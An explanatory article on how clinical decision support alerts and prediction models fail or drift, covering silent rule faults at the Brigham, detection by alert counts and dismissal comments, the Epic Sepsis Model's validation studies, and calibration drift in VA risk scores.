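Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms, but it often makes the thyroid gland underactive and occasionally overactive. The Brigham therefore wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). Its alert rule suggested ordering the test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a TSH test in the past year.

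The rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the drug's code in the record system changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their reminders continued. Patients who started it later had code 7099, so the rule never fired for them.

At first this made no difference, because new patients were not due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of missed reminders grew slowly. Suppose 100 patients take amiodarone, and each year 20 long-standing patients stop and 20 new ones start. About 80 will have taken it for more than a year. One year after the code change, the rule still covers all 80. After two years it covers 60, and after three years 40. The number falls gradually, and doctors still see the reminder regularly.

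In February 2013 one of the researchers tried to show this reminder while demonstrating the record system. It did not appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for over a year and had never had a TSH test. Staff corrected the rule the next day, and the number of alerts jumped.

During the fault the reminder fired 23,519 times, 29% fewer than the expected 33,293. That estimate of the shortfall may be somewhat high, because patients who had gone untested all became due at once when the rule worked again, which would have raised the later counts that helped set the trend line. The number of missed thyroid tests is unknown, since doctors could order one without a reminder.

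### The lead test reminder

After the amiodarone discovery, the team plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked through the graphs. A reminder about lead testing, which Massachusetts law requires regularly for children, stood out immediately. It prompted doctors to test children aged 23 to 29 months who had no result from the previous six months. Its daily count fell abruptly in 2009, and it then stopped until 2011. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had kept working, which may have made the gap harder to notice.

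The cause was hard to find. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a separate change log, but it had no entry for this rule after 2006. An automatic log showed that someone had edited the rule at about the right times, but a software fault had left the order of the edits unclear. The team finally had old backup tapes restored and compared the versions of the rule.

Someone had added conditions on the child's gender and smoking status without choosing values for them to match. The software treated these empty conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Someone later removed the conditions, also without recording the change. Wright and colleagues suggest that a staff member may have meant to edit a different rule. In that case the tests would have covered the other rule, and nobody would have had a reason to check the lead reminder.

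### Two faults that users reported

The other two faults produced too many alerts. Before a software upgrade, programmers had tidied the code that processed reminders, to stop variables in different parts of the program from clashing. They did not expect this to affect the reminders, but the system fired 1,240,017 alerts over the next few days, compared with the 380,835 expected from the trend. Recommendations for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening appeared in the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users reported the problem immediately.

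The antiplatelet reminder suggested a drug such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. In 2012 that service's server restarted, and a database fault then caused the service to identify no drugs as antiplatelets. The reminder began appearing for patients already on aspirin, and it fired almost four times as often as expected. Users complained almost at once, but the teams took several weeks to find and fix the cause.

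None of these rules learned from data, and in three of the four cases nobody had edited the rule. Their output still changed because they depended on drug codes, shared software and an outside service. The two faults that caused extra alerts drew complaints almost immediately, while the two that removed alerts lasted for years. Doctors can report a wrong alert when they see one, such as a mammogram reminder for a baby boy, but to notice a missing reminder they would have to remember that it was due.

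Wright and colleagues recommend testing rules in the live system after any related change, including rules that nobody meant to alter. Testers also need to create new test patients from the current drug list. A test patient created before November 2009 would have had the old amiodarone code, so the reminder would have kept working for that patient throughout the fault.

### What information officers reported

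To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, the team surveyed a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the senior staff (usually doctors) who oversee a hospital's clinical software. The team received 29 replies. Twenty-seven (93%) reported at least one malfunction in their decision support, and 19 reported at least one a year. Eleven chose "4 or more times a year", which overlapped with another option, "1–6 times a year".

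Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, with 18 officers naming each. Twelve said someone had switched a rule on or off by mistake. Twenty-four officers had learned of faults from users, while only nine had found any through continuing tests and six through reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

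The sample was small, and officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, so 93% is not a reliable national figure. But the officers could report only the faults they knew about, and given how long the Brigham's reminders were missing, some hospitals probably had faults that their officers had not yet discovered.

### Finding faults by counting alerts

In the case of the lead reminder, a graph revealed a fault that doctors had not reported, but few hospitals can inspect hundreds of graphs every week. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tried six automatic methods on four Brigham alerts with known faults. Some look for a changepoint, a date when the average count clearly changes. Another, ARIMA, predicts each count from earlier ones, so that an analyst can investigate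 when a prediction is far off.

Five of the methods detected the faults in the lead reminder and in a reminder about pneumococcal vaccination. The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, was the only method reported to detect the amiodarone fault. Methods that forecast from recent counts have difficulty detecting a slow decline, because the forecast falls along with the number of alerts. Four faults, all known in advance, are too few to give a general success rate.

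A larger test took place at Oregon Health & Science University, which uses Epic's commercial record system. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined up to five years of counts for 226 alert rules. The researchers used control charts, which factories developed to detect when a process goes wrong. A chart for counts has a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If an alert fires 100 times a week on average, the standard deviation is about √100 = 10, so a week with fewer than 70 or more than 130 alerts needs investigation. To catch smaller changes, the researchers also looked for eight counts in a row on the same side of the average, or six that steadily rose or fell.

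The charts were usable for 154 of the rules. They flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns that an expert had picked out by eye, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 rules that the expert considered normal, so the expert agreed with only 29% of the flags. These figures measure agreement with one person, and the researchers did not check every rule for faults. In all, the expert found 21 suspicious patterns. The team confirmed four as malfunctions, dismissed eight as expected changes, and could not explain the other nine, partly because Epic's system overwrote old versions of a rule when someone edited it.

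Neither users nor analysts at the hospital had noticed any of the four confirmed faults before the study. One was in an alert that reminded staff to give patients a flu vaccine before they went home. An analyst had to switch it on each autumn, and in two separate years that analyst was on leave and nobody else did it. Another alert flagged missing height measurements for cancer patients, which staff need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped because it applied only to one department, and someone had closed that department in the software.

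Flagging 62 rules over five years is about one a month, which seems manageable for a hospital with a dedicated analyst. Weekly checks in real time would probably produce more flags, since the same rule can cross a limit repeatedly. But the analyst would be investigating a change from the past week, while colleagues could still remember what they had altered.

### The right number of alerts for the wrong patients

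The number of times an alert fires does not show whether it reaches the right patients. If a rule fires 100 times a day, and a fault removes 30 alerts that doctors need and adds 30 that they do not, the total is still 100 and a control chart shows no change. A rule that has been wrong since its first day is also hard to detect, because its faulty count becomes the baseline. Such faults are common. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 faults from 14 US healthcare organisations and found that 37 had been present since launch.

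In the newer Epic system at Partners HealthCare, the Brigham's parent organisation, a rule prompted doctors to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The rule did not distinguish cyclosporine that circulates through the body from cyclosporine eye drops, which do not require the blood test. The number of alerts did not fall significantly when staff corrected the rule, so counting alerts would not have revealed the error. Doctors had pointed it out in the comments they typed when dismissing the alert, including "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

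In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues searched such comments for other faults. Of the 282 rules that fired during the study, 120 had at least ten comments. They judged 62 of these to be broken and another 13 to need improvement, together 27% of the 282. They called a rule broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic, so many of the 62 may have worked most of the time. But they did not investigate rules with few comments, which could also have had faults.

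They also ranked the 120 rules by how often the comments contained words or punctuation that suggested annoyance. Sixteen of the top 20 had a fault, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from a random choice. Partners began sending its decision support team a daily email of all the comments, with the angry ones highlighted. Comments have the opposite weakness to counts, because doctors can comment only on alerts that appear. Partners therefore monitors both, along with changes to rules and the codes they use.

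### Faults in commercial record systems

Most of the organisations that supplied the 68 faults used record systems from Epic, Cerner or Allscripts, and the causes were much like those at the Brigham. Fourteen faults came from mistakes in building a rule and 11 from mistakes in designing one. Ten arose when someone introduced a new code or term without updating the rule, and ten came from defects in the record software. In 33 cases the alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Users reported 37 of the faults, and they tend to notice unwanted alerts more than missing ones, so the true share of missing alerts may be higher. Wright and colleagues did not have enough information to classify the faults by their effect on patients.

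One hospital in that collection used an outside service to check whether the scans its doctors ordered were appropriate. A connection failed, and the record system received no results for four days. The service's advice normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day, but nobody complained when it stopped. Automatic monitoring found the fault because the count had dropped to zero.

The confusion over eye drops was not unusual either. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine faults involving how a patient takes a drug. Some produced unnecessary alerts and others suppressed necessary ones.

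Connecting two record systems can cause further problems. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been replacing its older system with a commercial one. When a site on the new system prescribes a drug, it sends the drug's identifier to a shared database. Software at sites on the older system uses that identifier to check new prescriptions against the patient's existing medicines and allergies, according to The Hospitalist. On 31 March 2023, staff at an older site found an incorrect medication order while prescribing for a patient. In *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), the VA's Office of Inspector General reported the wider problem, a coding error that had caused new sites to send inaccurate medication and allergy information to older ones. If a safety check receives the wrong allergy list, it can miss a dangerous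 prescription even when the software works as designed.

An alert can also become a nuisance when the hospital changes its practices. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, which also uses Epic. One warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. In April 2023 staff suddenly began dismissing it much more often, mostly at one site. The technical team found no error in its logic and no change to the software, but Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against covid at about that time. The timing suggests a connection, although nurses at the site, many of them new, also felt that monitoring isolation was not their job. The reviewers recommended showing the alert only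 to infection control administrators.

In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), hospital staff described more ordinary causes. Alerts go to the wrong people if the record does not list everyone on a patient's care team. Nurses and doctors also often enter abnormal vital signs some time after measuring them, which delays alerts that are meant to be immediate.

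## A sepsis warning model during the pandemic

Unlike the Brigham's alerts, which came from hand-written rules, the Epic Sepsis Model is a statistical model that Epic fitted to past patients' records. Hundreds of US hospitals use it to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. In the spring of 2020, the number of alerts rose sharply across four health systems, even though the model was locked. Later tests suggested that its alerts partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Epic has since rebuilt the model, though many hospitals were slow to switch to the new version.

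### From the patient's record to an alert

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It had trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's director of nursing informatics said the model used about 50 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders, other illnesses and past hospital visits.

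The model was a logistic regression. Each input had a fixed weight, and the software added up the weighted inputs to get a total, T, which it turned into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−T))

Multiplying this by 100 gave a score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis. The software recalculated it about every 15 minutes, and staff got an alert when it reached a threshold their hospital chose. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose six.

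Epic used billing codes to identify past patients with sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped test the model, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill differently and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. He said the model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them.

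### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

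The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold of six, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). Staff would therefore have had to assess roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported 15, which does not fit the paper's counts, and Singh also gave the figure as eight.

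The figure of eight applies only if staff assess each patient once. If they reassessed patients every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin in the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case.

Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model's 33% was better than chance. But doctors had already treated many of these patients. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

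Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.63 should not be read as drift. Patients and treatments had probably also changed since 2013, but nobody had tested the model at Michigan earlier with the same definition, so there was no baseline for measuring a decline. Performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, the model did worse where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

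Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

Epic also argued that patients had benefited, and it had better evidence for this claim. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care in which staff also saw the model's warning. Patients with sepsis in the warning group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner. Pharmacists and doctors responded to the warnings as a team, so the trial tested that arrangement as much as the score. A before-and-after study at another hospital found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) caution in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different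 Sepsis Definitions* that this study found its cases through billing codes, and that staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment has not improved.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Covid reached US hospitals a few months after the Michigan test period ended. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in Michigan, New York, Boston and St Louis. They used a threshold of six, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals by the date of the first covid case.

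| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first covid case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones. Nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first covid patient.

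A simple count of alerts could have given earlier warning if it had been adjusted for the falling number of patients. Suppose a hospital investigates when alerts rise by half. In these figures, total alerts per day did not pass that threshold until the week beginning on day 28. The share of patients with an alert passed it two weeks earlier, when it had risen from about 9% to 15%.

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the missing patients were relatively healthy. Their absence would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts would amount to only 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. At least 410 extra alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or who at least had records that looked more like those of patients with sepsis.

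Covid can cause fever, rapid breathing and low oxygen, all of which also occur in sepsis. The patients' data had clearly changed, which is data drift. There may also have been concept drift, if readings that used to point to sepsis now more often came from covid alone. Wong, Cao and colleagues could not tell, because they counted alerts without checking whether the alerts were correct. Other work found that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had covid, which suggests that data drift was the main cause. With or without concept drift, a correct alert for a patient with severe covid could still prompt unsuitable care, because hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

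### Learning from doctors' suspicions

Some of the model's inputs recorded doctors' decisions. Suppose that an antibiotic order adds 1.2 to the total T (an invented weight). A patient has a score of 2 when a doctor, worried about sepsis, orders antibiotics. The order multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3, and the score rises to 6.3. The doctor then gets a sepsis alert, although the patient's condition has not changed. If the patient does have sepsis, a later review that checks only the diagnosis will count the alert as a success.

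Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after such decisions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for infection in the blood) or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

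| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance when limited to the earliest scores. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly the same rate as among patients in general.

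Part of the drop occurred because the record holds less information early in a stay, so any model would do worse. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A larger fall would be expected if Epic's model relied on doctors' decisions, but the difference of 0.06 is much smaller than the model's total drop of 0.15. Doctors may also order a lactate test for a reason other than suspected sepsis, so some of the scores the researchers excluded could still have been useful.

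Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients.

This makes it harder to explain why a model gave a particular score. A method such as SHAP might correctly attribute most of a high score to an antibiotic order, but the doctor would learn nothing new about the patient from that. Reviewers therefore need to know the time and value of each input, and whether it measures the patient or records a clinician's judgement. They can then rerun the model without the orders to see whether it would still have raised an alert.

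A model that uses doctors' orders as inputs can also drift when doctors change their ordering habits. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier to everyone with a fever, scores will rise even if the patients are no sicker. A change like this may have added to the alerts in spring 2020, when doctors were treating an unfamiliar infection, but the 24-hospital study did not break the alerts down by input.

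### A version fitted to each hospital

The AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.47 describe a model that Epic replaced in 2022. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) still used the older figure, 0.63, in August 2026 as an example of how AI can fail in practice. Many organisations also kept the old model after 2022. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

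Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the ones before it. Its 66 inputs still include medicines given to the patient. Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also replaced its billing-code definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on both suspected infection and worsening organ function. Epic said Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first model.

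Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each fitted version 2 to their own data. They compared the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before staff suspected sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
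|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The old model kept running in the background, and its AUROC on the same patients was only 0.65 to 0.84. This direct comparison is the fairest evidence that version 2 is better. Version 2's accuracy also barely fell when the researchers excluded scores generated after staff had suspected sepsis, so it seems to depend much less on their decisions.

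False alarms remain common. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would assess about eight patients per case, as in 2021. They would find 60% of the cases, up from 33%, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Michigan's figures also leave out 30% of its sepsis cases, in patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a full blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score that early without that count.

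The table shows why a hospital should not copy another hospital's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught far fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

### How the choice of patients changes the result

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 of the model on 198,494 encounters in 2024 at Mass General Brigham in Boston. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train the model.

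The 0.89 is higher than the 0.63 from 2021 partly because 68% of these encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Most of them were at low risk and easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are more like those in the 2021 study, the AUROC was 0.75.

The researchers concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before treatment. This holds for scores from before antibiotics and blood cultures, but when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Their measure of precision rose even though the AUROC fell, so the restriction may have changed which patients they were comparing. They also checked accuracy week by week and found no drift, but this was a fairly easy test because the study covered less than six months, with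 no major change in patients or treatment.

The results also depend on how researchers handle a score that changes every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts system near Boston. They first gave each patient a single score, as most studies do. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

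Because nurses can't know in advance which eight hours will matter, the researchers also checked, for each hour of the stays, whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to spare their staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alert early in the stay could silence the one that would have come just before sepsis began. The four-system study found higher AUROCs for individual scores, 0.75 to 0.85 over the following 12 hours, perhaps because its hospitals had trained the model locally.

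Live alerts can also distort the test. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. The patient may then meet the definition because of the alert, which makes the model look more accurate and would also bias a new version trained on those records. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the hospitals introduced version 2. But those hospitals already used alerts from the old model, so their earlier rates may have been distorted in the same way. Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its scores, so the scores could not prompt cultures or antibiotics.

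## Risk scores in the US Veterans Health Administration

Most studies of Epic's sepsis model covered a few hospital systems over months or a couple of years. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the VA's hospitals and clinics, keeps records on millions of patients nationwide, so researchers can run an unchanged model on much the same population for up to a decade. They have done this with a risk score that the VA uses every week and with models that predict kidney injury. A group at Vanderbilt that includes Sharon Davis has also built a detector that raises an alarm when the gap between predicted and observed risks grows.

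### The Care Assessment Needs score

The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score ranks more than 5 million veterans in primary care by their risk of going into hospital or dying. Staff use it to decide who should get extra help, such as palliative care or a care management programme. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes six models behind the score, which predict hospital admission, death, or either one within 90 days or a year. The inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and past use of VA care.

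The score is a percentile from 0 to 99, so a veteran with a score of 90 or more is in the riskiest tenth. A score of 80 means a 13.6% chance of admission and a 4.1% chance of death in the next year, according to *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations*.

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tested the model that predicts admission or death within 90 days. The VA had fitted this logistic regression to records from 2016 and put it into use in January 2019. The researchers kept its original weights, calculated a score for every veteran in December of each year from 2016 to 2020, and checked the outcomes the following March. This gave them 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million people. In their main analysis, they counted anyone with a score in the top tenth as flagged.

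| Scores from December | Veterans with the outcome | Flagged veterans who had it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But between 2016 and 2020, the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without either outcome whom the model flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. They estimated that this increase amounted to 18,288 extra false positives. The AUROC stayed stable, but calibration worsened in the groups with the highest predicted risk.

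Counting alerts would have exposed the faults at the Brigham but could not have detected this change. The software ranks veterans against each other, so it flags a tenth of them every year no matter how ill they are.

Most of the extra false positives follow from the lower outcome rate. When a model always flags a tenth of patients, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome is:

sensitivity × outcome rate ÷ 0.10

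With the 2016 figures, this is 0.484 × 3.76% ÷ 0.10 = 18.2%. If sensitivity stays the same and the outcome rate drops to 2.97%, as it did by the last year, the result is 14.4%, almost exactly what the study found. The model still identified about half of the veterans who would be hospitalized or die. Because there were fewer of them, the top tenth included more veterans who would have neither outcome.

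### How much of the change was the pandemic

Kolla and colleagues associate the sudden shift with covid. They found that 19 of the model's inputs had changed markedly, mostly between the 2019 and 2020 scores. Veterans had fewer hospital admissions and in-person visits and more telehealth appointments, and their laboratory results and vital signs also changed. Diagnoses and medicines barely changed. In their summary, the researchers describe demographic, care-use and laboratory inputs as significant contributors to the drift. But when they refitted the model without the inputs they had identified, the drift was no smaller, as would be expected if most of it came from a change in the outcome rate.

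The timing also raises doubts about the pandemic's role. The largest drop came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The study misses this drop because it compares 2016 with 2018 as the period before the pandemic and 2019 with 2020 as the pandemic period. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only until March 2020, when the pandemic was just beginning to disrupt American hospitals. Even if admissions and deaths had stopped in the last two of those 13 weeks, the total would have fallen by about 15%, but it fell by 20%. Covid probably explains part of the decline, but something else must have contributed, perhaps a change in the patients or in how the VA recorded admissions.

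The drift also affected a measure of the quality of care. The VA tracks the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, which stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Among those who had a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, warned that the steady figure could mislead policymakers because the veterans it counted had changed. Parikh also noted that palliative care can help people who are not about to die, so these visits were not necessarily wasted. Many veterans score high because of serious mental illness or frequent admissions, and were never obvious candidates for palliative care.

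### Black and White veterans

Kolla and colleagues report drift only for veterans as a whole. Black veterans made up 18% to 19% of the total, so a moderate decline in sensitivity among them could easily change the overall figure by less than its margin of error, which was about two percentage points each year.

An earlier study, *Improving Racial Equity in the Veterans Health Administration* (Parikh, Linn and colleagues, 2021), did compare the groups, though for a single year. It used scores from 2016 and deaths in 2017, and counted scores in the top fifth as high-risk. The model missed 35.3% of the Black veterans who died and 26.5% of the White veterans who died.

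The model does not use race as an input, but it does use age, which List and colleagues describe as the most influential input for predicting deaths within a year. The Black veterans had a median age of 59, compared with 67 for the White veterans, and Black veterans tend to die younger. A model that relies heavily on age can therefore underestimate their risk. Giving Black veterans more weight when refitting the model hardly helped, reducing the missed deaths to 34.1% and 25.4%. These figures show a gap at the start of the period that Kolla and colleagues studied, but it is unknown whether the gap grew afterwards.

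### The case for audits and recertification

Kolla and colleagues argue that risk models should have to pass regular audits to remain certified. They compare this to monitoring drugs after they go on sale. An audit would check performance and calibration as well as changes in patients and ways of working, and regulators could set limits on acceptable drift. Hospitals would also alert staff in real time when a decline in performance was likely to affect care. Parikh wants each hospital to write a plan in advance for when to recalibrate or suspend a model, and to pause any quality measure that depends on a model that has become unreliable.

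The CAN score supports the argument for repeated checks, because its results changed even though its formula did not. But an auditor could easily reach the wrong conclusion. An auditor who looked only at false positives would fail a model that still found as many of the sickest veterans as before, and one who looked only at AUROC would miss the calibration error. Any official limit would have to specify the measure and how to adjust for a change in the outcome rate.

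The remedy also depends on how staff use the model. Ordinary recalibration changes the predicted risks but keeps patients in the same order, so it would not change who is in the top tenth. Recalibration matters much more when a doctor compares a patient's predicted risk with a fixed treatment threshold.

### Kidney injury models from 2003 to 2012

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) studied models that predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. They fitted several models to VA admissions from 2003 and ran them unchanged on admissions up to 2012.

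The methods included logistic regression, random forests (which average the results of many decision trees) and neural networks. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Over the same years, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If a model had kept predicting an average risk of 7.7%, its observed-to-expected ratio would have fallen from 1 to 0.81. The patients had also become older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

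In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their discrimination but lost calibration, and random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regressions. For predicting deaths, though, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

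For deaths, the more robust models were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients, probably because a flexible model describes unusual patients more accurately, so its accuracy falls less when they become common. For kidney injury, the models' calibration diverged when the links between inputs and outcome changed (concept drift). Flexibility offers less protection against concept drift because no model can learn from 2003 data how a treatment introduced in 2008 will change the risk.

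Davis therefore recommends checking regression models more often, though the problem affected every method. The kidney injury study also concluded that hospitals should update models when drift speeds up, not only on fixed yearly or half-yearly dates. To do that, hospitals need a way to detect when drift is speeding up.

### How the detector works

The Vanderbilt detector compares each prediction with the outcome once it is known. Its main parts are a moving calibration curve, a record of the errors and a window of recent patients (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*).

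The curve estimates the actual risk, c, among patients to whom the model gives a predicted risk of p. A standard logistic calibration curve has the form:

ln(c / (1 − c)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

When a is 0 and b is 1, c equals p and the model is perfectly calibrated. A negative value of a lowers the estimated risk for everyone. A value of b other than 1 means the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough.

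Each time an outcome arrives, the software adjusts the curve slightly. Let y be 1 if the patient had a kidney injury and 0 if not, and let η be a small step size. In its simplest form the adjustment is:

new a = a + η × (y − c)

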